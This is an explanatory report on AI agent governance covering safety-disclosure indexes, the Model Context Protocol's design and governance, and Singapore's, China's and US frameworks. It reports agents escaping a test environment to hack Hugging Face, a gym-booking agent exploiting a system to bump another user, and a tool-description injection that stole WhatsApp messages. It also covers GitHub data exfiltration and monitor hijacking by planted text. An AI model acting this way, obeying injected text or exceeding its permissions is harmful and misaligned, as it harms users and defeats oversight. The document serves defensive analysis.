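Only nine fields stayed the same. Staufer and colleagues modified, split or merged old fields to make 16 others, added 16 new ones and deleted eight. They call their edition "a revision rather than a reiteration" and claim only that both editions show developers publishing little about safety and new agents arriving faster. The table supports the first trend, but the evidence for the second is weaker because both editions cover only products available at the end of the year. Older agents that had disappeared are missing, so the lists would lean towards recent releases even if the pace had been steady. A better comparison would use only the agents that appear in both editions and the nine unchanged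 fields.

### What an empty field means

An empty field means that the researchers found no public information. The company may still have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Staufer and colleagues raise it about the Chinese companies in particular, only one of which had published a safety framework. Few companies sent substantive comments, so the team could seldom learn whether a company had unpublished information or none at all.

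The index lists incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, so as many as 22 of the 135 empty safety fields may only mean that nobody had reported a problem. Benchmark scores are also a doubtful measure of safety disclosure, because they mostly measure how well an agent does its work. The finding that 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results is more informative than the total number of gaps.

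The counts also depend on judgement. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known incidents, but the paper now reports 227 and eight. The paper lists four agents with their own system cards in its findings but only two in a case study.

Filled fields can be just as hard to interpret, since they contain 14 words on average. Claude Code's entry on internal safety evaluations reads in full: "Opus 4.5 system card contains section on agentic misuse." Opus 4.5 is one of the models Claude Code can run on, so even the best-documented agent in the index relies partly on tests of a model. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze platform, but gives neither the method nor the results. A company could fill most of the fields this way without showing that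 its agent is safe. Casper and colleagues did not turn the index into a scorecard, partly because they worried that developers would game it with selective disclosure.

Companies that disclose a lot can still have serious failures. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Google and Meta soon reported that their AI had also hacked other organisations. The index could not have given much warning of the OpenAI break-in because it excludes systems that companies use only internally.

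The index does show how little an outsider could check about these agents. At the end of 2025, a business choosing among the 30 could find independent safety tests for only three.

### An official register

Kolt suggested in 2025 that governance institutions could maintain their own index as a first step, but said this would not be enough. Casper and colleagues proposed linking such an index to registries of AI models, so that developers would report on models and agents in one place. A regulator could require developers to answer, whereas the researchers relied on voluntary responses, and it could update entries as products change. Meta released its Muse agent in September 2026, too late for either edition of the AI Agent Index, and it quickly passed four million users, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Staufer and colleagues conclude that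 voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

An official register would need a stricter definition of an agent than a research project does. Casper and colleagues could use their judgment in borderline cases, and they warn that the field is hard to classify neatly. A company would want to know in advance whether it had a legal duty to register. It is also unclear who should register an agent that a business builds on a platform like HubSpot's, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customer cannot inspect the model.

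A register would also miss people who don't intend to register. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device. They call for independent incident reporting that covers more than the largest developers. Such reports would catch some harms from unregistered agents, but only after the damage had begun.

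As of early December 2026, no government appears to run a public index of agents' safety features. Singapore has come closest to an official register of agents, but for a different purpose. The government's technology agency is building an internal register to track the owners and activities of agents that public officers use, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). In November 2026 a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national register where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. The government replied that it was still assessing the need for one, The Straits Times reports.

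Estonia has drafted a law under which a person could register one "agent code", to separate their own actions from those of a program acting for them. Cybernetica, which helped build the country's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. According to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, the company objected that registration without strong authentication would weaken security. Like the identifiers Chan and colleagues proposed, the Estonian codes would show whom an agent acts for, but not whether anyone had tested it.

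New York will collect more safety information from the developers of models, but not from those who only build agents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register with the state by 1 January 2027. They will then have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports for their models. A new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, which could produce some of the outside test results that most agents in the index lacked. The EU's AI Act also requires documentation of general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Most agents in the second edition run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a company that only builds an agent on one of these models would probably not have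 to register in New York.

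## The Model Context Protocol and the foundation that maintains it

Developers who publish little about their agents still need a shared way to connect them to other companies' software. Many have settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication between AI-driven services. In July 2026 the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many of these are probably automated systems downloading the same kit repeatedly.

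MCP is a set of rules for exchanging messages, but some of those rules settle questions that a regulator might otherwise have to answer, such as whether a company may reuse a customer's login elsewhere. Capitalized words show how strict each rule is. A program that breaks a MUST rule does not comply with the protocol, while SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons and MAY marks something as optional.

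### One request, step by step

Suppose the airline in the Miami example runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The traveller's assistant contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with servers. The whole application, including the client and its connection to a language model, is called the host.

The client requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name such as "search_flights", a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies its inputs. The host gives this list to the language model. When the traveller asks for a flight, the model selects the search tool and fills in the destination and date. The client sends this "tool call" to the server, which runs the search and returns the flights. The model uses them to write its answer or choose the next step. If the date is in the past, the server returns an error with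 an explanation, so the model can correct the date and try again.

When a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish, it returns a question instead of a result, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature to ask users before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data.

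Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and use them without a separate command from the user. The model therefore reads what a server's owner writes about a tool, so that text is a convenient place for a prompt injection. Clients must treat a server's labels for its tools' behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server.

### Access tokens

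An airline could let any agent search its fares, but it would want to know whose account an agent is using before selling a ticket. MCP makes authorisation optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains how to provide it with OAuth for connections over the web.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The airline's server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The refusal should also list the necessary permissions, which OAuth calls scopes.
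2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the traveller's browser. The traveller logs in there and approves the permissions.
3. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client checks where the code came from and exchanges it for an access token. The exchange also requires a secret that the client created earlier, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
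4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the airline's server checks it each time.

The assistant never handles the traveller's password, and the airline can cancel the token without locking the traveller out. If the agent later tries to spend frequent-flyer miles without permission, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can ask the traveller to approve it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, expects these requests for approval to matter more for agents than for ordinary apps, because an agent's task may run for a long time and need new permissions. The airline still has to define useful scopes, and the token could include the traveller's $700 limit only if the airline had created a way to express it.

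The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens issued for another service and forbids it to pass on the tokens it receives. If the airline's server needs to reach a hotel's system, it has to get a separate token. Without these rules, a hostile server could collect a traveller's token and use it at other companies.

| Question | MCP's answer | Strength |
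|---|---|---|
| Does a server have to use MCP's authorisation system? | No | Optional |
| May a server accept a token meant for another service? | No | MUST NOT |
| May a server pass on a token it received? | No | MUST NOT |
| Which permissions should a client request? | Only those it needs | SHOULD |
| How long should an access token last? | A short time | SHOULD |
| Can a person refuse a tool call? | Yes | SHOULD |

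The firmest rules concern messages that a server can inspect. Servers must also "implement proper access controls", but developers mostly have to judge for themselves what counts as proper.

### What the application decides

The introduction to the Model Context Protocol specification includes the principle that users must understand and consent to all access to their data and all actions. The protocol cannot enforce this. A server that receives approval for a purchase cannot determine whether the user pressed a button or the host application sent the approval automatically. The specification recommends confirmation prompts and visible signs that a tool is running, but leaves their design to the application.

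The NSA found that some applications have no way to record a user's approval. It also warned that a server can often change what it does after the user has approved it, without asking again. Researchers demonstrated this danger by connecting an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server that at first offered a harmless tool. After its second use, the malicious server changed the tool's description to instructions that made the assistant hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack required no flaw in the WhatsApp server, because the assistant already had permission to read the messages.

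A valid token can also grant too much access. The NSA describes a case in which users gave an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, blanket access to their public and private projects. A compromised tool could then copy private material into a public project. Narrower permissions would have helped, but MCP's rule against using a token at another service would not have, since everything happened inside GitHub.

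### The version of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, a client began by exchanging introductory messages with a server, which could then issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of the same server and had to either send each client back to the copy that held its session or make all the copies share session records. The new version removes the introductory messages and the sessions. Each request carries the information needed to process it, so any copy can answer.

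A shop may still need to remember what is in a customer's basket. Its server can give the basket an ID, which the model includes in later calls. A server with logins should check on every call that the caller has permission to use the basket, even if the caller has the ID. On a server without logins, anyone who has the ID can use the basket, so the specification recommends IDs that are hard to guess and expire soon.

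Removing session IDs is a small loss for the identification schemes that Chan and colleagues proposed, because each MCP server issued its own IDs and a second shop could not have recognised them. Clients should still state their software's name and version with every request, but this information is self-reported. The specification now also describes how to carry labels from Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's preview of the release, these labels let a company follow one tool call from the assistant through the MCP server to the systems behind it. An investigator could use such a record to reconstruct how a mistaken order was made, if the companies involved had kept their parts of it.

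The new version also includes direct discovery. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to answer a request for its supported versions, features and identity, but clients don't have to ask. This helps only a client that already has the server's address. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes search services that would let agents find tools and other agents across the internet without anyone having to install each one first. However, a person also decides whether to trust a tool when installing it. The NSA advises caution about letting agents find tools dynamically unless someone verifies where the tools come from.

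Extensions are optional additions with their own maintainers and version numbers. The MCP Apps extension lets a server display forms and charts inside a conversation, and the Tasks extension gives the client a reference for checking the progress of a long job. Developers can try out a feature as an extension without imposing it on everyone, but a safety feature that remained an extension would also be optional.

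Web requests must now name the tool in a header, the part of a message that network equipment reads first. This may help companies control their agents, because a company's gateway can block a file-deleting tool without reading the whole message. Servers reject requests whose header and content do not match.

PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that developers who had built on sessions, including advertising companies, had to adapt their software. The project has promised to give at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature in future.

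### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation. Its first projects also included goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page now lists ten projects, including software for running agents in closed environments and for managing their access to tools.

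The list also includes Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents. An agent publishes a description of its skills and login requirements, and another agent can then send it a task and receive questions, progress reports and results. The Miami assistant would use MCP to call a hotel's search tool and choose a room itself, but it could use Agent2Agent to give the whole job to the hotel's own agent, without either company having to reveal how its agent works.

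The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies for membership. The prices below apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Level | Price | Voice in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
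| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

There are only eight Platinum memberships, and all are taken. The founding holders were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each has one representative on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board, and Zhong Wu of Shopify took the seat for Gold members in January 2026.

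The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. Members at every level can join the foundation's working groups, on subjects including identity, security and regulation. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put total membership at 190 organisations in May, including universities and government agencies.

Joining the foundation has not always given members influence. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's site, Pineda (2026) admits that members' path from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy".

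### Who can change the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced its own governance system and a formal procedure for proposing changes in July 2025, months before the foundation existed. The foundation's board does not vote on the protocol's wording.

Suppose a computer scientist wants the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to require a user's confirmation before every payment. Under the project's *SEP Guidelines*, the scientist has to persuade one of its working groups to sponsor the idea. The proposal must explain its effect on security and existing software, and it needs a working prototype, not just pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). The sponsor then takes the proposal to the Core Maintainers, the small group that runs the project, who meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or return it with comments. They look for a clear benefit, support from other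 developers and a good fit with the project's plans.

After a proposal is accepted, its author still has to write the specification text and complete a reference implementation, a program that shows how the rule works. If the change affects how programs behave, someone must also add an automated test and match each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal with a check or a documented reason for not having one. A rule that requires a person's confirmation would be hard to test, because the test could observe only the message the client sends.

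The Model Context Protocol project's governance rules assign roles to individuals and reserve no seats for companies. Submitting a proposal does not require foundation membership, and authors who lack the necessary access can ask their sponsor to submit it.

However, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation entity must approve those changes. The roles have no term limits. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. In an April 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, Soria Parra announced Delimarsky's promotion and welcomed Clare Liguori of Amazon as a Core Maintainer. The six other Core Maintainers include Liguori, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and at least one more Anthropic employee, Paul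 Carleton.

### Standards bodies and volunteers

MCP depends on the work of older organisations, which are also drafting specifications for agents. The IETF, the body behind Web Bot Auth, has no membership fee and works largely through open mailing lists. It maintains OAuth, and the July version of MCP follows a draft of OAuth 2.1 that the IETF had not yet finished.

Under OAuth, developers traditionally register their app with a service in advance, but an agent may need a server that its developer has never heard of. Another IETF draft addresses this problem, which agents make more common. In the draft, an app's ID is a web address where the developer publishes details about the app, and the authorisation server looks them up there. This is now MCP's preferred method. It links an app to a web address but does not show that the app is trustworthy, and it cannot by itself stop one program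 on a user's computer from impersonating another.

At the W3C, engineers from Google and Microsoft have worked on WebMCP, a proposal that would let a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the browser. They developed it in a community group, which anyone can join for free and whose drafts are not W3C standards. The OpenID Foundation maintains specifications that MCP uses to find authorisation servers, and it has a community group on identity for AI. In a 2025 paper, the foundation concluded that existing standards suit an agent working within one organisation better than agents that work across organisations or delegate to one another.

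OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers publish widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. The list starts with goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent, for example with a prompt injection. It also covers misuse of tools, abuse of an agent's permissions and failures that spread from one agent to another. Security practitioners can use the list to decide what to test, but it does not define message formats, so developers still need protocols to build the defences.

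### Speed, control and security

The strongest argument for company-led protocols is speed. The NSA was calling MCP a "de facto standard" about eighteen months after its release, while its developers were relying on an unfinished version of OAuth. Requiring prototypes and tests also exposes problems that a committee might overlook on paper. Nalley cites MCP Apps as an example of what neutral governance makes possible. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, combined their ideas into one extension that works in both ChatGPT and Claude.

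Critics question how neutral the arrangement is. Melvin Carvalho, replying to Joshua Cornejo in the W3C mailing-list thread *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), wrote that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". That criticism fits the board and the Technical Committee, where eight companies hold guaranteed places and universities have no vote. It fits MCP less well, since nobody has to pay to propose a change. The concern there is that two Anthropic employees could block a change that every other maintainer supported. They are expected to explain their reasoning in public, and the specification's licence lets anyone unhappy with the result copy and modify it. However, a modified copy would be of little use until other companies' programs supported it.

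MCP's first version had no authorisation system. The project added one in March 2025, and that June it began requiring clients to specify which server a token was for, a change Delimarsky championed. In May 2026 the NSA concluded that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model" and compared MCP to early web protocols. Its criticisms included missing logs, poor approval procedures and weak control over how long tokens last.

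The July version tightened the checks on authorisation servers and removed the sessions that an attacker could have hijacked, but authorisation is still optional and short-lived tokens are still only recommended. Improvements to the specification also do not help servers whose owners never update them. The NSA noted that many popular MCP servers no longer had active maintainers and advised organisations to scan their own networks for servers that anyone could use without logging in.

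## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

The Model Context Protocol leaves many safety decisions to the companies that run agents, including when an agent has to stop and ask a person. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital industries, gives advice on those decisions in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

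IMDA released version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and on 5 June it added a case study from the drug maker MSD. The revision kept the original four areas of advice and added guidance on the risks of several agents working together, warning signs that human reviewers have stopped paying attention, and changing an agent that is already running. It also added 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, and IMDA's own guide to deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls.

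Suppose a shop in Singapore that sells kitchen appliances online wants an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. The agent can read orders, chat with customers and send money back to their cards. IMDA sets no amounts or error rates, so the shop would have to choose its own. The shop's figures below are invented.

### Limits set before deployment

The first area is assessing and bounding risks upfront. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how much damage a mistake would do and how likely the mistake is. Damage depends on things like access to personal data, the power to change records and whether anyone can reverse the action. Mistakes become more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complicated or the agent reads material from strangers. The refund agent moves money, sees home addresses and reads whatever customers type, including prompt injections. Some of its work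 may not need an agent. If the courier confirms that a parcel is lost, a conventional program can pay the refund.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, contributed an example of how to sort tasks. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The shop could sort refunds the same way.

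| Request | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, item returned, nothing unusual | Pays the refund | Audit a sample every two weeks |
| $50 to $500, or a claim that is hard to check | Collects evidence and recommends a decision | Approve, change or reject it |
| Over $500, or signs of fraud | Passes the case on | Handle the whole case |

IMDA prefers to put these limits in the software around the model, because a customer's message might override limits written into the agent's instructions. The shop's refund tool would reject any payment over $50 without a staff member's approval, and any refund on someone else's order. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does something similar with its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total, and separate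 hardware blocks anything else. A cap on the total would help the shop too, because a thousand mistaken refunds of $45 would each pass the $50 limit.

The agent should also have its own identity, which other systems can verify and which is linked to a responsible person or department. IMDA recommends keeping these identities in one central list, so that a company can find and remove agents it no longer needs. Permissions should expire, and employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA concedes that current identity systems work poorly for agents that serve several people or start agents of their own. Chan and colleagues designed their linked identifiers for these cases.

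Some risk will remain, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. In the shop's case, part of that risk falls on customers, who might not get money they are owed.

### Responsibility and approval

The second area is making people meaningfully accountable. In the shop, managers would decide what the agent may do, the product team would build, test and monitor it, and the security team would try to break it. If the shop buys the agent, IMDA advises it to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract and to ask for features such as a log of tool calls. A buyer who can't get these should look for another product or give the agent less to do. By default, MSD lets agents that come with outside software work only within that software.

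Companies that make business platforms publish little about safety, so a buyer may have to press for this information. A supplier might share more with a paying customer.

IMDA recommends that a person approve the agent's most significant actions, which can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may add their own limits. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. If the shop followed these examples literally, someone would have to approve every refund and reply to a customer. Elsewhere, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount. Two shops could therefore follow the framework and supervise their agents very differently.

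### Human approval at scale

IMDA argues that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It cites agents' speed, reviewers' fatigue, and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. This bias gets worse as agents improve, because reviewers see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look closely.

The cost of checking also matters. If the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and a person spends one minute on each, checking them takes more than 33 hours a day, or about four full-time jobs. If a person checks only 5 percent of them, it takes less than two hours.

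IMDA proposes replacing constant approval with fewer and clearer requests, checks on the reviewers, and automatic monitoring of everything else. A request should be short and state the risk. In complicated cases, the reviewer should be able to edit the agent's plan as well as accept or refuse it. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to change them. It explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a command the user approved in advance starts to look suspicious.

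To check the reviewers, the shop would record how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean they approve everything without reading it, but it may also mean the agent is usually right. Response times help distinguish these cases, since nobody can judge a disputed $400 refund in two seconds. A more direct test, which IMDA does not suggest, would be to mix in a few deliberately wrong refund requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

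Refunds that nobody approves in advance need a different check. If one in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18 percent chance of containing a mistake, so the fortnightly audit would find common errors and miss most rare ones. Automatic alerts have to find the rest, for example by flagging a customer who claims five refunds in a week. IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, although Shavit and colleagues warned that the same planted text may hijack both the agent and its monitor. If no reviewer is available, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse the action.

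### Controls, tests and logs

The third area covers technical measures before and after launch. For example, IMDA suggests using Model Context Protocol servers, which sit between the agent and the company's systems, to filter sensitive data and log what the agent does. It also recommends letting agents connect only to servers on an approved list.

Before launch, IMDA recommends four main kinds of test.

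| What to test | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task execution | Does a customer with a broken kettle get the right amount? |
| Compliance with policy | Does a $300 claim reach a member of staff? |
| Use of tools | Does the agent check the order before it pays? |
| Robustness | If the payment system stops responding halfway, does the customer get paid twice? |

The shop should repeat each test, because the same complaint may produce different results on different days. It should also examine the agent's steps, not just the outcome. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only the user's booking might have counted this as a success.

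Agents that work well alone can also fail when they work together. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, responsible for protecting revenue, blocks the large ones. Some customers would then not receive the refunds they were promised, even though each agent had passed its own tests.

Two of the case studies describe attempts to make an agent fail. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested an internal assistant at the property company City Developments by logging in as users with limited access and asking indirect questions about data they were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. The shop could run a similar test by logging in as one customer and asking about another's order. In the other case study, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its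 screen. An agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, and an agent that tested chatbots sometimes opened web addresses on a malicious chatbot's instructions.

IMDA advises organisations to launch agents gradually after testing them. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without access to Model Context Protocol servers. The refund agent could start by drafting decisions for staff, then pay small refunds to a few customers.

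The log should cover the conversation, the agent's stated reasoning and every tool call, giving priority to payments and record changes. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. For the shop, this would mean storing each complaint with the order, the amount refunded, the rule that allowed the refund and the name of anyone who approved it. The agent's stated reasoning can be misleading, so an investigator should rely more on the tool calls. Each alert needs a planned response. An odd refund could wait for a scheduled review, but a sudden burst of them should pause the agent.

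A shop that changes its agent should review the change in proportion to the risk. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model and a lighter one for minor changes such as refining the prompt. But it also warns that small changes can have large effects. For example, a new sentence telling the agent to be generous with unhappy customers could cost the shop more than a new model would. Rerunning the old tests after every change would help guard against this with little effort.

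### Customers and staff

The fourth area is to enable end users to act responsibly. IMDA recommends telling customers in the chat that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. The software company Workday gives users of its recruitment agents a list of things the agents can't do, such as making hiring decisions. The shop's equivalent would be a notice that only staff decide refunds over $50.

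Employees who work with an agent need training in its common mistakes. IMDA adds that they should keep practising the work it takes over, partly because new staff learn a job through routine tasks. Someone also has to be able to do work such as processing refunds if the agent breaks down.

### Contributors, legal force and use

IMDA thanks 62 organisations under "industry" and eight government bodies, including the financial regulator. The 62 include Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Tencent, Mastercard and several banks, as well as the Singapore Computer Society, a professional association. None is a university or a recognisable consumer group, although the government's competition and consumer commission took part. Consulting customers would have been useful because they are the people most likely to notice a wrongly refused refund.

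The framework is voluntary, as Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* points out. Companies don't have to file anything or report failures to IMDA, and they face no penalty for ignoring the advice, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties. Other laws still apply. In The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, says it is "too early" to settle how to assign liability for an agent's errors, but that consumer protection law applies however a company provides its service. The shop therefore could not excuse an unlawful refusal by blaming its agent.

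Singapore may go further than this framework. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported Teo's plans. A month later another minister, Jasmin Lau, told parliament that the government was working with industry and regulators on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

The evidence that companies use the framework is weak. The case studies show that companies already do much of what IMDA recommends, but IMDA asked for examples of responsible deployment, so failures were unlikely to appear. Some of the work also predates the framework. GovTech began its gradual launch in October 2025, three months before version 1.0. None of the case studies compares an agent's error rate before and after a company adopted the advice.

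The testing recommendations have had the clearest follow-up. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools and data an agent used, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. The same day, Chee reports, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. IMDA thanks four of the five, including PwC and Resaro, in the framework. These four know the subject well, but they also earn money when other companies decide that their agents need testing.

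### China's measures on agents

Raji and Bashir (2026), two information scientists at the University of Illinois, wrote in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* that Singapore's framework appeared to be the only formal one for agents. China issued its own framework, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents* (translated title), on 8 May 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published it jointly with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry.

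The Opinions both regulate and promote agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the Opinions, which list 19 uses the government wants to encourage, as part of its "AI plus" programme. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) cites the programme's target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for agents and similar products. It also says that regulators were worried about privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

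Some of the advice in the Opinions is close to Singapore's. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the Opinions sort decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. The shop's table of refunds has the same three levels, with the shop's staff in place of the user.

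Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners quoted by China Policy, thinks the Opinions mainly address governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, and give them rules for trials and wider use.

News reports made the Opinions sound more binding than the text does. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. In the translation that the newsletter Sinocism edited, the regulators only "support the formulation of mandatory standards" for healthcare, transport, media and public security, so those standards still have to be written.

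For other agents, the Opinions encourage self-regulation, ratings of companies' conduct, and disciplinary action for offences such as false advertising and hiding defects. Stronger enforcement would have to come from other laws, and the government plans more legislation on AI. It already has some powers over agent companies. China Policy notes that just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

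China does have binding rules for AI services that imitate people, which the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued in April 2026. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that the rules require security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the government. They took effect on 15 July, but companies responded earlier. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Tencent removed a feature for custom agents in June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable theirs in July. Some of Tencent's users protested because they had lost their chat histories.

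The measures cover services for sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer-service bots and workplace assistants. They would not apply to the refund agent, even though it can move money, which a companion chatbot usually can't do.

| | Singapore's framework | China's Opinions | China's measures on human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Organisations that deploy agents | Mainly public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms, in Wang's reading | Providers of AI services for sustained emotional interaction |
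| What companies must file | Nothing | Nothing specific until further rules appear, though reports expect filing in high-risk sectors | Security assessments and algorithm filings |
| Who enforces it | Nobody, though consumer and other laws apply | Industry bodies, with regulators acting under other laws | Probably the Cyberspace Administration and the other departments that issued it |

HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes China's approach as top-down and Singapore's as bottom-up. This fits, since IMDA collected companies' existing practices while Chinese ministries chose the uses and promoted a national target. The two governments also differ in how they would identify agents. IMDA asks each company to keep its own list, whereas China is exploring a national registration platform, which City News Service says would give agents digital IDs so that the authorities can trace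 them. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the country's first national standard for connecting agents, produced in June 2026, as a unified identity system. A national system could help a shop in one city check an agent from another, which a company's private list can't do, but it would also give the state a record of whose agents were acting where.

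## The US standards agency's work on agent identity

Company lists like Singapore's and a national registry like the one China is exploring are useful only if other systems can tell one agent from another and check what each may do. In the United States, much of this work falls to NIST, which publishes guidelines and example designs but cannot punish anyone who ignores them. In January 2026 the agency asked the public about the security of agents, and by October it had published ten design tenets for identifying and controlling them.

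### The request for information and the initiative

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the government's main contact for companies that want to test their AI systems or do joint research. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, reports in *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) that CAISI asked developers, deployers and security researchers for case studies and recommendations by 9 March. CAISI planned to use the responses for voluntary guidelines.

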